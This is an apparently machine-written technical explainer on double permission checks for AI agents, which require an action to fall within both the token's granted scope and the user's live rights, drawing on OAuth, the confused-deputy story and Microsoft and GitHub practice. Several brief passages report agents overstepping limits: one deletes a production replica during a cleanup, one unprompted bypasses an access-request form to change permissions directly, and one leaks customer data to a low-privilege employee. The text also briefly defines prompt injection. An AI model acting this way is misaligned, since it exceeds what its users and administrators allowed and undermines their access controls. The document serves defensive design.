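# Double permission checks for AI agents: the token's granted scope and the user's current rights

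## Tokens, scopes and user rights: what the two checks compare

A double permission check determines whether software may act for a person. The service receiving a request carries it out only if the software holds a grant covering the action and the person could perform the same action at that moment under their own account.

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then performs them on other systems, such as a mail server or a code repository. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guidance document from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project of the standards body OASIS, describes enterprises that already give agents access to sensitive data and security-relevant operations. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls an outside service as a client application,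 so most of what engineers learned about permissions for web and mobile apps also applies to agents.

### One request and its parties

Suppose Alice, a programmer, asks her agent why last night's build failed. To answer, the agent has to read a file in repository A on a code-hosting service. Most such services give outside software access through a standard called OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. Alice is the *resource owner*, the party able to grant access. Her agent is the *client*. An *authorization server* issues credentials to the agent, and a *resource server* (from here on, "the service") holds the data. One company may run both servers, and they may even be the same machine.

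In the usual sequence:

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, along with a list of the access it wants.
2. Alice signs in there and approves or refuses.
3. If she approves, the authorization server sends a short-lived code back to the agent by way of her browser.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the authorization server, hands in the code and receives an access token.
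5. The agent sends the access token to the service with its request for the file.
6. The service validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

The agent never receives Alice's password. Before OAuth, people commonly gave outside programs their passwords, and Hardt lists three problems with this. The programs had to store the passwords, they got far more access than they needed, and users could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

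An *access token* is a credential that replaces the password. Hardt defines it as "a string denoting a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". The agent usually cannot read the string, but the service can either read these details from the token itself or use the token as a reference to look them up.

The *scope* is the part of the token that matters most for permissions. In OAuth it is a list of short strings that each add access, and the authorization server defines what they mean. Microsoft's scopes for its Graph interface, which covers mail, files and chat, have names like `Mail.Read` and `Files.Read`. `Chat.ReadBasic` lets an app list a person's chats, while `Chat.Read` also lets it read the messages. An authorization server may grant less than the client asked for, but it must then tell the client what it granted. A permission check should therefore use the scope of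 the issued token, not the scope the agent requested.

*Consent* is the approval in step 2, which doesn't always come from the user. Microsoft lets users approve access to their own data and lets administrators consent for everyone in an organisation. Some organisations don't let ordinary employees approve anything. The owner of a service can also preauthorize a particular app, so that users get no prompt. So a grant may exist that Alice never looked at.

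### What the token permits and what Alice may do

In step 6, the service validates the token and serves the request. The sequence includes no check of whether Alice herself may read the file. OAuth leaves that check to the service, which has its own records of who may do what.

Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives several examples of those records, including roles, ownership, group membership and access control lists (lists attached to a resource that name who may use it). Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, lets certain administrators delete any of an organisation's applications, and lets everyone else delete only the applications they own. SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, checks that a user has owner or reader rights over a file before opening it. A token need not contain any of this information. It might permit "delete applications" without indicating which applications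 belong to Alice.

Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* states that consent controls what the application may do but not what the user may do. In its example, an app has permission to update every user's profile in an organisation. The administrator who approved that permission judged that the app handles profile updates properly. That approval does not give people who run the app the power to edit their colleagues' profiles.

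The *granted scope*, S, is the set of actions the agent's token permits. The user's *live rights*, R, are the actions the user may perform according to the service's own records when the request is made.

### Whose identity the request carries

R only makes sense if the service knows which user the request is for. An agent can present itself in three ways, which differ on this point.

In *delegation*, the agent acts for Alice under its own identity, and the service receives both names. In *impersonation*, the agent uses Alice's identity alone. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for swapping one token for another, describes the impersonating party as indistinguishable from the person it impersonates, within the rights the token covers. An impersonation token can still cover few rights or expire quickly, but the service can't apply rules specific to the agent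 or record afterwards that the agent acted instead of Alice.

*App-only access* involves no user. The agent acts under its own identity and grant, as a nightly backup program might. Jones and colleagues note that acting on one's own behalf is neither delegation nor impersonation. OAuth has a separate procedure for it, the client credentials grant, in which the program authenticates as itself.

Microsoft explains that an app with delegated access and the `Files.Read.All` permission can read only the files that the signed-in user can open. With app-only access, a permission of the same name lets an app read any file in the organisation. An agent that uses app-only access to answer Alice's questions is exposed to the confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party gets a more privileged program to misuse its authority.

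GitHub makes delegation visible. When an app posts a comment for a user, the page shows the user's picture with the app's badge on top of it. According to GitHub, the audit log lists the user as the actor and marks the request as coming from an app's token. A developer who wants the activity to appear under the app's name instead has to authenticate as an installation of the app, which is GitHub's version of app-only access.

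South reports that AI agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and wants delegation to replace impersonation. The Coalition for Secure AI also prefers delegation for anything beyond simple tool-like operations. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) go further and say a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the specific action.

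The same agent can use different modes at different times. It might index documents overnight under its own grant and answer Alice's questions under delegation the next morning. The mode therefore belongs to the request, and a service has to establish it each time. (Product terms muddy this a little. Microsoft uses "delegated access" for any access on behalf of a signed-in user, and its examples concern whether the call succeeds, with little about which identities the service can tell apart.)

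### The overlap

For a request made on a user's behalf, the *effective permission* is the set of actions that appear in both S and R:

effective permission = S ∩ R

The double check allows a requested action *a* if *a* is in both S and R, and otherwise refuses it. Its two halves are the *scope check*, which tests whether *a* is in S, and the *rights check*, which tests whether *a* is in R.

An "action" here means an operation together with the thing it operates on, such as "read this file". Scopes are often much coarser. `Files.Read` names no file, so in set terms it covers reading any file the service holds, and R limits this to the files Alice may open.

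In Microsoft's worked example of the two checks, Alice uses an app to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. The file is either in her own drive or in somebody else's, and the app either has `Files.Read` for Alice or does not. The service returns a standard web status code, 200 for success or 403 for refusal.

| | App has `Files.Read` for Alice | App lacks `Files.Read` for Alice |
|---|---|---|
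| File is in Alice's OneDrive | 200: access granted | 403: the app has no grant |
| File is in another user's OneDrive | 403: Alice has no right to the file | 403: both are missing |

The request succeeds in only one of the four cells. In the lower left cell, the service refuses it even though nothing is wrong with the token. All three refusals carry the same code, so the code alone does not show which check failed. Microsoft adds that the example is simplified and that the real OneDrive also handles cases such as shared files, where Alice has rights over a file in another person's drive. Such cases change how the service works out R, but the same rule applies.

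GitHub says that a user access token, which an app uses to act for a person, "only has permissions that both the user and the app have". If the app can write to a repository but the user can only read it, the token can only read it. The same rule determines which repositories the token can access. If the app and the user each have access to two repositories, with one in common, the token works only on that one.

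Unlike plain OAuth, GitHub's system uses fine-grained permissions instead of scopes, and the "scope" field returned with a new token is always an empty string. Code that looked there for S would find nothing, because S consists of the permissions that the app itself holds. The app must also be installed on the account that owns the resource. An app installed only on Alice's personal account cannot reach her employer's repositories, even though she can.

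None of this came out of work on AI agents. Hardt's framework dates from October 2012 and Jones's token-exchange standard from January 2020. Microsoft illustrates the rule with a PDF reader and an office app that helps staff choose reviewers, and GitHub states it for apps in general. Newer guidance mostly extends the old model. Microsoft lets agent identities request the same two kinds of permission as other apps, delegated and app-only, but blocks a set of high-risk ones. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example of an invoice-processing agent, the services enforce both the agent's scopes and the user's at every step. One sample rule allows a payment only if the agent has the invoice-agent role and the user is an accounts-payable analyst. It also sets limits on the amount, the supplier and a risk score.

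AI agents have changed how the client arrives at its requests. A conventional app acts on button clicks and completed forms, which South regards as a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent works out what to do from free-form text, documents and images, some of which may come from strangers. In *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

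### Alice's three repositories

For example, Alice's company keeps three repositories, A, B and C, and the service treats reading and writing as separate actions, so there are six possible actions. Alice may read all three and write to A and B. Her agent's token permits reading A and B and writing to B and C.

R = {read A, read B, read C, write A, write B}

S = {read A, read B, write B, write C}

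S ∩ R = {read A, read B, write B}

Alice has five rights, the token permits four actions, and the agent may perform three for her.

| Action | In S? | In R? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read A | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read B | yes | yes | allowed |
| Write B | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read C | no | yes | the scope check refuses |
| Write A | no | yes | the scope check refuses |
| Write C | yes | no | the rights check refuses |

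It may look odd that the token permits writing to C when Alice can't do so herself. There is an unremarkable way for this to happen: an administrator approved the agent once for the whole team, and some of Alice's colleagues do write to C. (Alice might also have had the right once and lost it.)

The refusals have different remedies. If Alice wants her agent to write to A, somebody with the authority to consent can widen the grant, and the agent can get a new token. The rights check would still refuse writes to C, however broad the new token, until somebody changed Alice's own access to the repository.

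## Why one check is not enough

A service could check only the token's granted scope, check only the user's current rights, or check both once and trust the result afterwards. All three designs are simpler to build than the double check, but each allows requests that the double check refuses.

Suppose Alice's agent received its token on Monday, with the grant and rights listed above. At noon on Tuesday an administrator takes away her right to write to B, which leaves her with

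R = {read A, read B, read C, write A}

while S stays as it was. That afternoon the agent tries all six actions.

| Request on Tuesday afternoon | Scope check only | Rights check only | Both, on Monday only | Both, at each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read A | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Read B | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Read C | refused | allowed, wrongly | refused | refused |
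| Write A | refused | allowed, wrongly | refused | refused |
| Write B | allowed, wrongly | refused | allowed, wrongly | refused |
| Write C | allowed, wrongly | refused | refused | refused |

### Checking only the agent's grant

The first column matters most when many people share one agent. An article contributed to The Hacker News by the security company Wing Security describes a technology and marketing firm of roughly 1,000 employees whose marketing team used such an agent. The firm gave it broad access to Databricks, a data-analysis platform, so it could serve people in several roles. John, a new hire with deliberately limited permissions, asked it to analyse churn (the rate at which customers leave). The answer contained detailed, sensitive data about specific customers that John could not have opened himself.

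The article does not name the firm, and Wing sells software for finding gaps of this kind, so the story is an illustration, not a verified incident. But the mechanism is ordinary. The agent's grant covered the data, so a scope check would pass, and the decision did not depend on what John was allowed to see. According to the article, logs in such systems attribute the activity to the agent, so an investigator might not find John's name.

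*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines the same failure. It occurs when an agent uses its access to a resource on behalf of the user who started the task, and that user lacks access to the resource. In the paper's example, someone without access to the personnel database asks for every employee's salary, and an agent with administrative access runs the query.

The agent itself might notice that John shouldn't have the data, but this is not a reliable safeguard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent without a permission can also ask another agent that has it, and the second may accept the request as legitimate.

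### Checking only the user's rights

An agent that runs with its user's full rights can't give John any new access, but it can misuse the access he already has. *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026), an article by WorkOS, which sells login and permission software, describes a hypothetical senior engineer with full access to her company's infrastructure. She asks her agent to "clean up old resources", and it deletes a production replica. A check of her rights would not have stopped the agent, because she was allowed to delete the replica.

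Even if the engineer is responsible for what she delegates, whoever gave her those rights was relying on her judgement about when to use them, not the agent's. Michael Scott, the security chief of the data-security company Immuta, makes this argument in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He wants companies to treat agents as lower-trust identities, because they may find ways of doing a job that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions.

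In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, without being told to, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly. If the system checks only the user's rights, such a call fails for an ordinary employee but succeeds for an administrator.

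### Checking both, but only once

WorkOS recommends the intersection of the user's permissions and the agent's scope, and describes a token exchange that produces a token for that overlap. If the service then checks only that token, it is using the third design in the table. The overlap was correct on Monday, but the agent can still write to B on Tuesday, when the user no longer can.

WorkOS also says that the user's permissions need to be evaluated at each tool call. Its worked example is less strict because it picks up changes in the user's access only at the next token exchange. Until then, a stale grant still works unless the service checks its own records.

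### The guarantee and its premises

With both checks at each request, the service can offer a guarantee:

The service allows a user's action only if, at that moment, the action is within both the token's granted scope and the user's rights.

The agent can perform only actions in S ∩ R, which are those allowed by both the token's granted scope and the user's current rights, so neither party gains authority through the other. Alice can't use the agent to do something she couldn't do herself, and the agent can't use Alice's rights to do something outside its grant.

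*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions for a confused deputy: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy holds it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. If the service enforces the guarantee, the first and last conditions can't both hold for a request made on the user's behalf.

The guarantee only limits what can happen. It does not promise that useful actions go through, or that Alice wanted the ones that do, and instructions injected by a stranger can still steer the agent anywhere inside S ∩ R. It also rests on four premises:

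1. The service checks every route to the resource.
2. It identifies the right user.
3. Both checks concern the same action on the same object.
4. Both answers are still current when the action takes effect.

Permission checks must cover every route to a file, a requirement much older than AI agents. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) describe a reference monitor, a guard that examines each request for an object and decides whether to grant it. An agent may have several ways to reach the same file, such as the service's programming interface, a browser where Alice has signed in, a command line and a search index built from the repository. If the double check covers only the programming interface, the agent can read the file by another route with whatever authority that route carries. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes tools that intercept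 an agent's browser traffic or confine the processes behind its tools, since checks on the agent's declared tool calls may miss activity in either place. Vuppala closes a route by withholding its credential from the agent. The agent's connection can only look up permissions, and a separate service holds the credential for changing them.

If the service picks the wrong user, both checks can work correctly and still produce the wrong result. Suppose one agent serves Alice and Bob at the same time and attaches Bob's name to Alice's request. The service checks Bob's rights and approves the request, so Alice receives something only Bob may see. The risk is greater if the model fills in the user's name from the conversation, because anyone whose text reaches the conversation can then try to choose the user. WorkOS says developers should take the identity from the signed-in session and pass it explicitly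 into every call. Even then, a person may have different accounts in different systems. In Vuppala's main example, a hypothetical employee called Emily asks for access to a dashboard, and a trusted link maps her company sign-in to her account in the analytics application. If that link were wrong, the application would check somebody else's rights.

The third premise fails easily when the two halves of the check use different levels of detail. For example, the token permits the agent to write to Alice's repository C, but Alice may only read it. The scope check tests for write permission and passes. If a careless rights check tests only whether Alice has any access to C, it passes too, and the agent then writes to a repository that Alice can't write to.

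An agent can also pass the checks for one object and then act on another. Two dashboards may have the same display name, or a file name may come to point to a different file. In Emily's case, the agent asks her to choose if two dashboards match, and from then on the workflow uses system identifiers instead of names. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the object a request refers to before deciding whether to allow it, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

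If the answers are out of date, the guarantee holds for the time of the check, not the time of the action. This can happen even in a service that checks each request, because an action may wait in a queue after it is checked. Zhou and Zhang mention a message still waiting to be sent after somebody has withdrawn approval for it. A manager has to approve Emily's access, and she may have moved off the customer account by the time he does. The service that grants access therefore checks her eligibility again just before it makes the change, and checks that the manager still has authority over the dashboard.

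### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from a short paper by Norm Hardy, *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy calls the story in it nearly true, with inessential details changed. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`, and they could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

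The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system found the home files license and allowed it. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse files in other directories, since users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to that directory may want output in it. It could refuse `(SYSX)BILL` by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to modify the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when somebody else later added the license.

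He argues that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user who ran it and from its license, and it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. The compiler could therefore write to any file that either its license or its user's authority allowed. This is the union of the two sets of permissions, whereas the double check allows only their intersection.

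(Retellings often simplify the story. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), give the compiler access to the billing file so that it can write billing information there, and say in a footnote that they have changed this. In Hardy's version the compiler had no business with the billing file at all. The difference matters below, because the write that an intersection wrongly blocks is the one to the statistics file.)

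### What the intersection does to the compiler

Suppose Tymshare had used S ∩ R. The compiler's license covers only SYSX, so to write to its users' files at all, it would first need a wider grant that let it write output files in any directory. The user's rights cover the user's own files but nothing in SYSX.

| Write | Union, as at Tymshare | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging output to the user's own file | allowed | allowed |
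| Debugging output to `(SYSX)BILL` | allowed, wrongly | refused |
| Statistics to `(SYSX)STAT` | allowed | refused, wrongly |

Requiring both the compiler and the user to have permission protects the billing records. It also stops the compiler from collecting statistics, because the user has no right to write to the statistics file and shouldn't have one.

An exception that always lets the compiler write to `(SYSX)STAT` would also let a user destroy the statistics by naming that file as the destination for debugging output. Hardy warns that anyone who tries to solve the problem by other means has to protect the statistics file too. The compiler should be allowed to write to the file when recording statistics but not when saving a user's debugging output, so a rule based only on the program, the user and the file can't handle both cases correctly.

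While working on a user's task, an agent may also need to act on its own behalf, for example by adding to an activity log that its users may not edit or by updating a usage counter. If the service treats these writes as requests from the user, the rights check refuses them.

Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. It would use its own license to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, so an attempt to write that output to the billing file would fail, as it should. Hardy was not satisfied, because some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the new call didn't easily extend to permissions other than file access.

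### Java's explicit claim of privilege

Java's designers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. A web browser written in Java had to run small programs from strangers alongside its own trusted code. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes the solution that Netscape, Microsoft and Sun all adopted, with small variations.

When one procedure in a program calls another, the computer adds a record called a frame to a list called the stack. The newest frame belongs to the procedure now running, and below it are the frames of its caller, its caller's caller and so on. In the Java systems each frame also had an owner, usually whoever had signed the code. Before a dangerous operation such as opening a file, the system went through the frames from newest to oldest:

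1. If local policy forbade the frame's owner to use the resource, the system refused the request.
2. If the frame had explicitly enabled its privilege for that resource, the system allowed the request and stopped looking.
3. If the frame had explicitly disabled the privilege, the system refused.
4. Otherwise it moved on to the next frame.

If the search reached the end of the stack, Netscape's version refused the request and the other two allowed it. So in Sun's and Microsoft's versions, if no caller had enabled a privilege, every caller on the stack had to have permission for the request. This is again an intersection of permissions, over any number of parties.

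The second step provides the exception that Hardy's compiler needs. Code could call `enablePrivilege` to take responsibility for an operation, and the system then ignored the older frames. If the compiler ran under Sun's version, called by the user's code, it would enable its privilege just before writing the statistics and drop it straight afterwards. The statistics write would succeed because the search would stop at the compiler's frame. When the compiler wrote debugging output, its privilege would not be enabled, so the search would continue to the user's frame. The system would then refuse the write if the user had named `(SYSX)BILL` or `(SYSX)STAT` as the output file, and allow it if the user had named their own file. This gives the right result in all four cases, which neither the union nor the plain intersection did.

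Untrusted code also could not use an enabled privilege by getting the trusted code to call it. The untrusted code's frame would then be the newest, so the search would fail there before reaching the trusted code's frame.

But this only works if the programmer puts the claim to the program's own authority in the right place. A compiler that enabled its privilege at startup and kept it would lose the billing file again. In an AI agent, the claim belongs in the ordinary code around the model, such as the routine that writes the log. If the model could claim the agent's own authority by calling a tool, text in a document might trigger that call.

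### A notation for "the agent, for Alice"

Wallach and Felten wrote their paper partly to answer the criticism that stack inspection seems ad hoc. They translated stack inspection into a logic that Abadi, Burrows and colleagues presented in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), and proved that their decision procedure never allows a request that the logic doesn't justify. They believed the procedure also never refuses a request that the logic justifies, but they had no complete proof.

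Abadi and colleagues start from the observation that the answer to "who is speaking?" is often not one name. They call anything that can make a request a *principal*, and build compound principals out of simple ones. Writing A for Alice and B for her agent, three of these matter here:

- A ∧ B makes a request when A and B both make it, as with a joint signature.
- B | A, read "B quoting A", makes a request when B says that A makes it. A may never have said so.
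- B for A is B acting on A's behalf, with evidence that A has delegated to B.

A fourth form, B as R, means B acting in a limited role R (here R is not a set of rights). Each resource has an access control list, which may name both simple and compound principals.

In the calculus, A ∧ B is closer to the opposite of the double check, even though both parties take part. A joint request implies a request from each party separately, so if the list names only Alice, A ∧ B is granted access because she would be. Together the two have at least the powers of either. A service that treats the agent as Alice's cosigner could therefore end up with Hardy's union.

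B for A, meaning agent B acting for Alice (A), is a separate principal, so an access-list entry for Alice alone does not give it access. Someone has to decide what the agent may do for her and write that into the list. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention". The double check is one such policy. It allows B for A to perform an action exactly when the list allows A to perform it and the action is in B's granted scope.

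Some policies deliberately go beyond the intersection. In one of their examples, a file server lets a machine read a program that the user may run but not read, because the machine is trusted to run the program without showing it to the user. In another, the server blocks a workstation known to be malicious from reading a user's files, even though the user has logged on there. A similar policy could protect Hardy's statistics file. Its access list could admit the compiler in a statistics-writing role but not the compiler acting for a user, so if a user named the file for debugging output, the write would fail.

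The calculus leaves out timestamps and lifetimes, so it can't be used to tell whether an answer is still current. A fairly general version of the access decision also takes exponential time, so Abadi and colleagues turned to a restricted form that they thought was practical.

### The capability objection

Hardy drew a more radical conclusion from the story, reflected in his paper's subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented". A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass it another for the output file. The compiler would use the appropriate capability for each write. A user without a capability for the billing file would have nothing to pass, and knowing the file's name would not help.

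Miller and colleagues generalize this into an objection to access control lists. In a list-based system, one party can name a resource while another supplies the authority to use it, and confusion arises when the two are combined. They also object to *ambient authority*, which a program uses without selecting it. For example, a Unix program presents no particular credential when it opens a file, and the request either succeeds or fails.

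The objection applies to the double check as well. When Alice asks her agent to fix a typo in one file, the agent has every permission in S ∩ R, including permission to write to any other file in repository B. Both checks still pass if the agent gets the file name wrong or takes it from a malicious comment. In a capability school design, Alice would give the agent access to only the one file. *Proof-of-Continuity* raises a related objection to tokens, which is that anyone who holds a token can use every privilege it carries, whether or not that use continues the request being served.

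The best reply to the objection is that an agent may use the wrong capability. Suppose John's firm gives the shared agent a capability for the customer database because some of its users need that data. When John asks about churn, the agent has to use only the capabilities that came with his request, not its own. Miller and colleagues accept that this takes care. They say that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs, and that a deputy has to keep track of which authority is for which purpose. A compiler can do that in a few lines of fixed code, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that hold their operator's credentials, act as users, read untrusted content and blend all of this into one context. Their decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. If such an agent picks the wrong capability, John gets the data. Checking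 John's rights at the database blocks the request whichever capability the agent uses.

Abadi and colleagues note that when a user delegates by passing on a limited set of rights, as in capability systems, the service never checks that the delegate is a reasonable one. It doesn't look up the user's current rights either. Miller and colleagues show that revocation is still possible if Alice gives out a forwarder in place of the resource and keeps a switch that turns it off, which also cuts off anyone the recipient shared it with. But someone has to set up the forwarder beforehand. To end Alice's access, her employer would need its own switch on every capability she might have passed to an agent, whereas if the service checked her current rights, the employer would only have to change one record.

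Companies already have rules about who may open what, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes limiting agents by those rules as more realistic than recreating the rules for agents.

None of this addresses the complaint about the typo, where the agent has far more authority than the task needs. That requires narrowing the token's scope, S. For example, Emily's confirmation covers one agent, one account, one dashboard and one action, and it expires if unused. It is close to a capability, except that the service still checks her eligibility before granting anything. Hardy was wary of such mixtures and wrote that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. The risk is smaller when both mechanisms must agree, because narrowing S can only remove actions from S ∩ R. However, a narrower scope leads to refusals,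 and someone must decide what the agent will need for each task.

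## Deciding whose rights count

The first design decision is whose rights R stands for, because a service can't compute S ∩ R until this is settled. The answer is obvious for a personal assistant, but with a shared agent there are several people to choose from. Teams often skip this decision. Microsoft's (2026) guidance on least privilege for agents describes teams that never settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. After an incident, their logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call or under what role.

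### Four candidates for one request

Suppose Alice built an agent that fixes bugs in her company's repositories and shared it with other teams. Carol is now the agent's owner, the person responsible for it. Dave, a customer, emails a bug report about the code in B, and Bob, who works in support, asks the agent to fix the bug. The token again permits S = {read A, read B, write B, write C}, and Alice has her original rights.

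| Whose rights count | R | S ∩ R | Bob's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, the requester | read A | read A | The agent can't open B |
| Carol, the owner | read A, read B, read C, write C | read A, read B, write C | The agent can read B but not fix it |
| Alice, the builder | read A, read B, read C, write A, write B | read A, read B, write B | The agent fixes the bug |
| Dave, whose data triggered the work | none | nothing | The agent can't do anything |

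Using Alice's rights would let Bob change a repository that he can't read, but a team in a hurry will be tempted to use them because only her rights get the bug fixed. With Carol's rights, the agent could show Bob the code in B or write to C for him. Using Dave's rights is harmless here only because he has none. If a senior engineer had sent the bug report, Bob could have used her access by forwarding her email.

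When a person asks for something, the service should establish who that person is (the next section explains how) and use their current rights as R. If the company wants support staff to get bugs in B fixed, it can give them that right, or the agent can draft a change for somebody with write access to approve.

Carol is a poor candidate because she can be responsible for the agent without letting it use her access. Microsoft separates responsibility from access in Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own accounts in a company's directory. Each agent identity must have at least one *sponsor*, who decides whether the business still needs the agent and requests access for it. An agent can also have an owner, Microsoft's term for its technical administrator, but this is optional.

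Authority can also pass in the other direction, because whoever controls an agent's credentials can, in practice, use the agent's grant. Compass Security (2026) tested Entra's agent *blueprints*, templates that hold the credentials for a family of agents. A blueprint's technical owner, but not its sponsors, could add a new credential and use it to act as any agent in the family.

Dave's email matters more if it starts the agent without Bob. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building agents, has *event triggers* that run an agent when something happens, such as a message arriving. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the agent then follows its author's instructions and any that come with the event. Dave can therefore influence the agent without an account, but his email isn't evidence that he has any rights. If he had signed in to a support portal and filed the bug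 there, he would be a requester, and the service could check his rights.

### The builder's stored credentials

Copilot Studio calls the builder the *maker*, and lets makers connect an agent's tools with their own accounts. For the bug-fixing agent, this would work as follows:

1. Alice adds a repository tool to the agent and signs in to the code-hosting service. Copilot Studio stores the connection.
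2. Bob asks the agent to fix the bug in B.
3. The agent calls the service over Alice's connection.
4. The service looks up Alice's rights, finds that she may write to B, and makes the change.

The rights check worked correctly, but it checked Alice's rights instead of Bob's. Bob can now use everything that Alice's connection allows, and the only control left on him is the list of people who may open the agent. That list can't allow him to read A while preventing him from writing B.

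Microsoft's (2026) article on ten common mistakes describes a help desk agent whose maker connected it to a company database and decided that users needn't sign in because only colleagues would use it. The article also describes makers who use their own credentials for convenience during testing, then publish the agent without changing them.

Copilot Studio normally sets a new tool to use the end user's credentials and warns makers who switch to their own, although Microsoft acknowledges that some tools default to the maker's. Administrators can remove this choice. The control for doing so was due for general release on 25 August 2026 and would be off by default, according to a Microsoft notice copied by itelio. As of July, a Microsoft roadmap entry (2026) listed another feature in development that would stop people from sharing agents that rely on a maker's credentials.

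When maker credentials are blocked, each tool call needs a signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. Microsoft warns that the change immediately applies to every tool of every agent in the affected environment.

Microsoft's documentation is less clear about whose credentials event triggers use. *Add an event trigger* says they can use only the author's credentials. But a Microsoft notice copied in D365Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* announced triggers for June 2025 that would run with each user's own credentials. A team that depends on triggers should test which account its triggers use.

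### A nightly report after Alice leaves

Alice also set up an agent that reads A and B every night and writes a summary of failed builds to a file in B. It uses a token she authorised months ago with the same S. On Friday she leaves the company, and an administrator disables her account. The company has three ways to handle Monday night's report.

| Authority for the job | Does it continue? | Which check disappears? | What must replace it? |
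|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's remaining authorization | No, if the service checks her live rights | The rights check, if the job does continue | A new grant, either to the agent itself or from a current employee |
| The agent's own identity | Yes | The rights check | A grant for this job alone, with an accountable owner and an expiry date |
| Delegation from Carol, after she approves | Yes, as far as her rights allow | Neither, but R is now Carol's | Carol's own consent and a new token |

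Once Alice has no rights, S ∩ R is empty and the service correctly refuses both the reads and the write. How soon this happens depends on how quickly news of her departure reaches the service. If the report still arrives weeks later, either the service is accepting a stale grant or somebody forgot to remove her rights. Microsoft's list of mistakes includes such *orphaned agents*, which may keep running and reading data after their owners have left.

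Running the job under the agent's own identity is app-only access. R no longer applies, so the effective permission is all of S. The company shouldn't reuse the old grant, because S includes writing to C. Alice didn't have that right, so the job couldn't write to C under her identity, but the agent now could. The new grant should only allow the job to read A, read B and write one file in B, which is all the report needs. The service can still look up the agent's own access each night, so an administrator can turn it off. But no person's rights limit the job any more, so whoever approves the grant has to decide in advance what is acceptable.

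That approval covers only the scheduled job. If Bob asks the same agent on Tuesday morning why a build failed, he is making a request, and the service should check his rights. (Who may read the finished report is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

If Carol approves the job and delegates to the agent, both checks still apply. With the rights in the first table, the agent can read A and B for her, but it can't save the summary to B because she may not write there. The company can give her that right or put the file in C, where her rights and the token's scope both allow writing. A nightly job also needs a service that accepts her authorization while she is asleep, so this option won't work in a system that requires a live sign-in for each tool call.

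Changing an agent's owner does not count as approval. Pentyala (2026) describes a rule in Microsoft's administration tools that reassigns ownerless agents in bulk to the former owner's manager. The rule applies to agents made with Agent Builder, a simpler tool than Copilot Studio. For shared agents more generally, Microsoft (2025) says a new owner can edit and delete the agent and gets any files the previous owner uploaded to it. A reassignment can therefore give Carol documents without anyone checking that she is allowed to see them.

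In Entra, a change of sponsor may also go unnoticed. Microsoft says sponsorship passes automatically to a departing sponsor's manager, but it warns in separate guidance that without workflows to notify people, the agent keeps its permissions and nobody knows they are now responsible for it. The software consultancy Simform doubts that the transfer is automatic. It reads the operating instructions to mean that an administrator must add a transfer task to the company's leaver workflow, and that the departing employee's record must name a manager. Microsoft does list the transfer as a task for administrators to select. Simform gives the example of a finance manager who builds a reconciliation agent and later resigns, three months after her own boss left. Her manager field is blank, so the agent keeps running with a former employee accountable for it.

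### How current products draw the line

Some newer products make developers state whether an agent acts for a user. WorkOS's *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026) describes Agent Auth, a product in early access that gives each agent a fixed ceiling of permissions. A *delegated* agent acts for a signed-in user and gets only the permissions in the ceiling that the user also has. An *autonomous* agent has no user and gets every permission in the ceiling.

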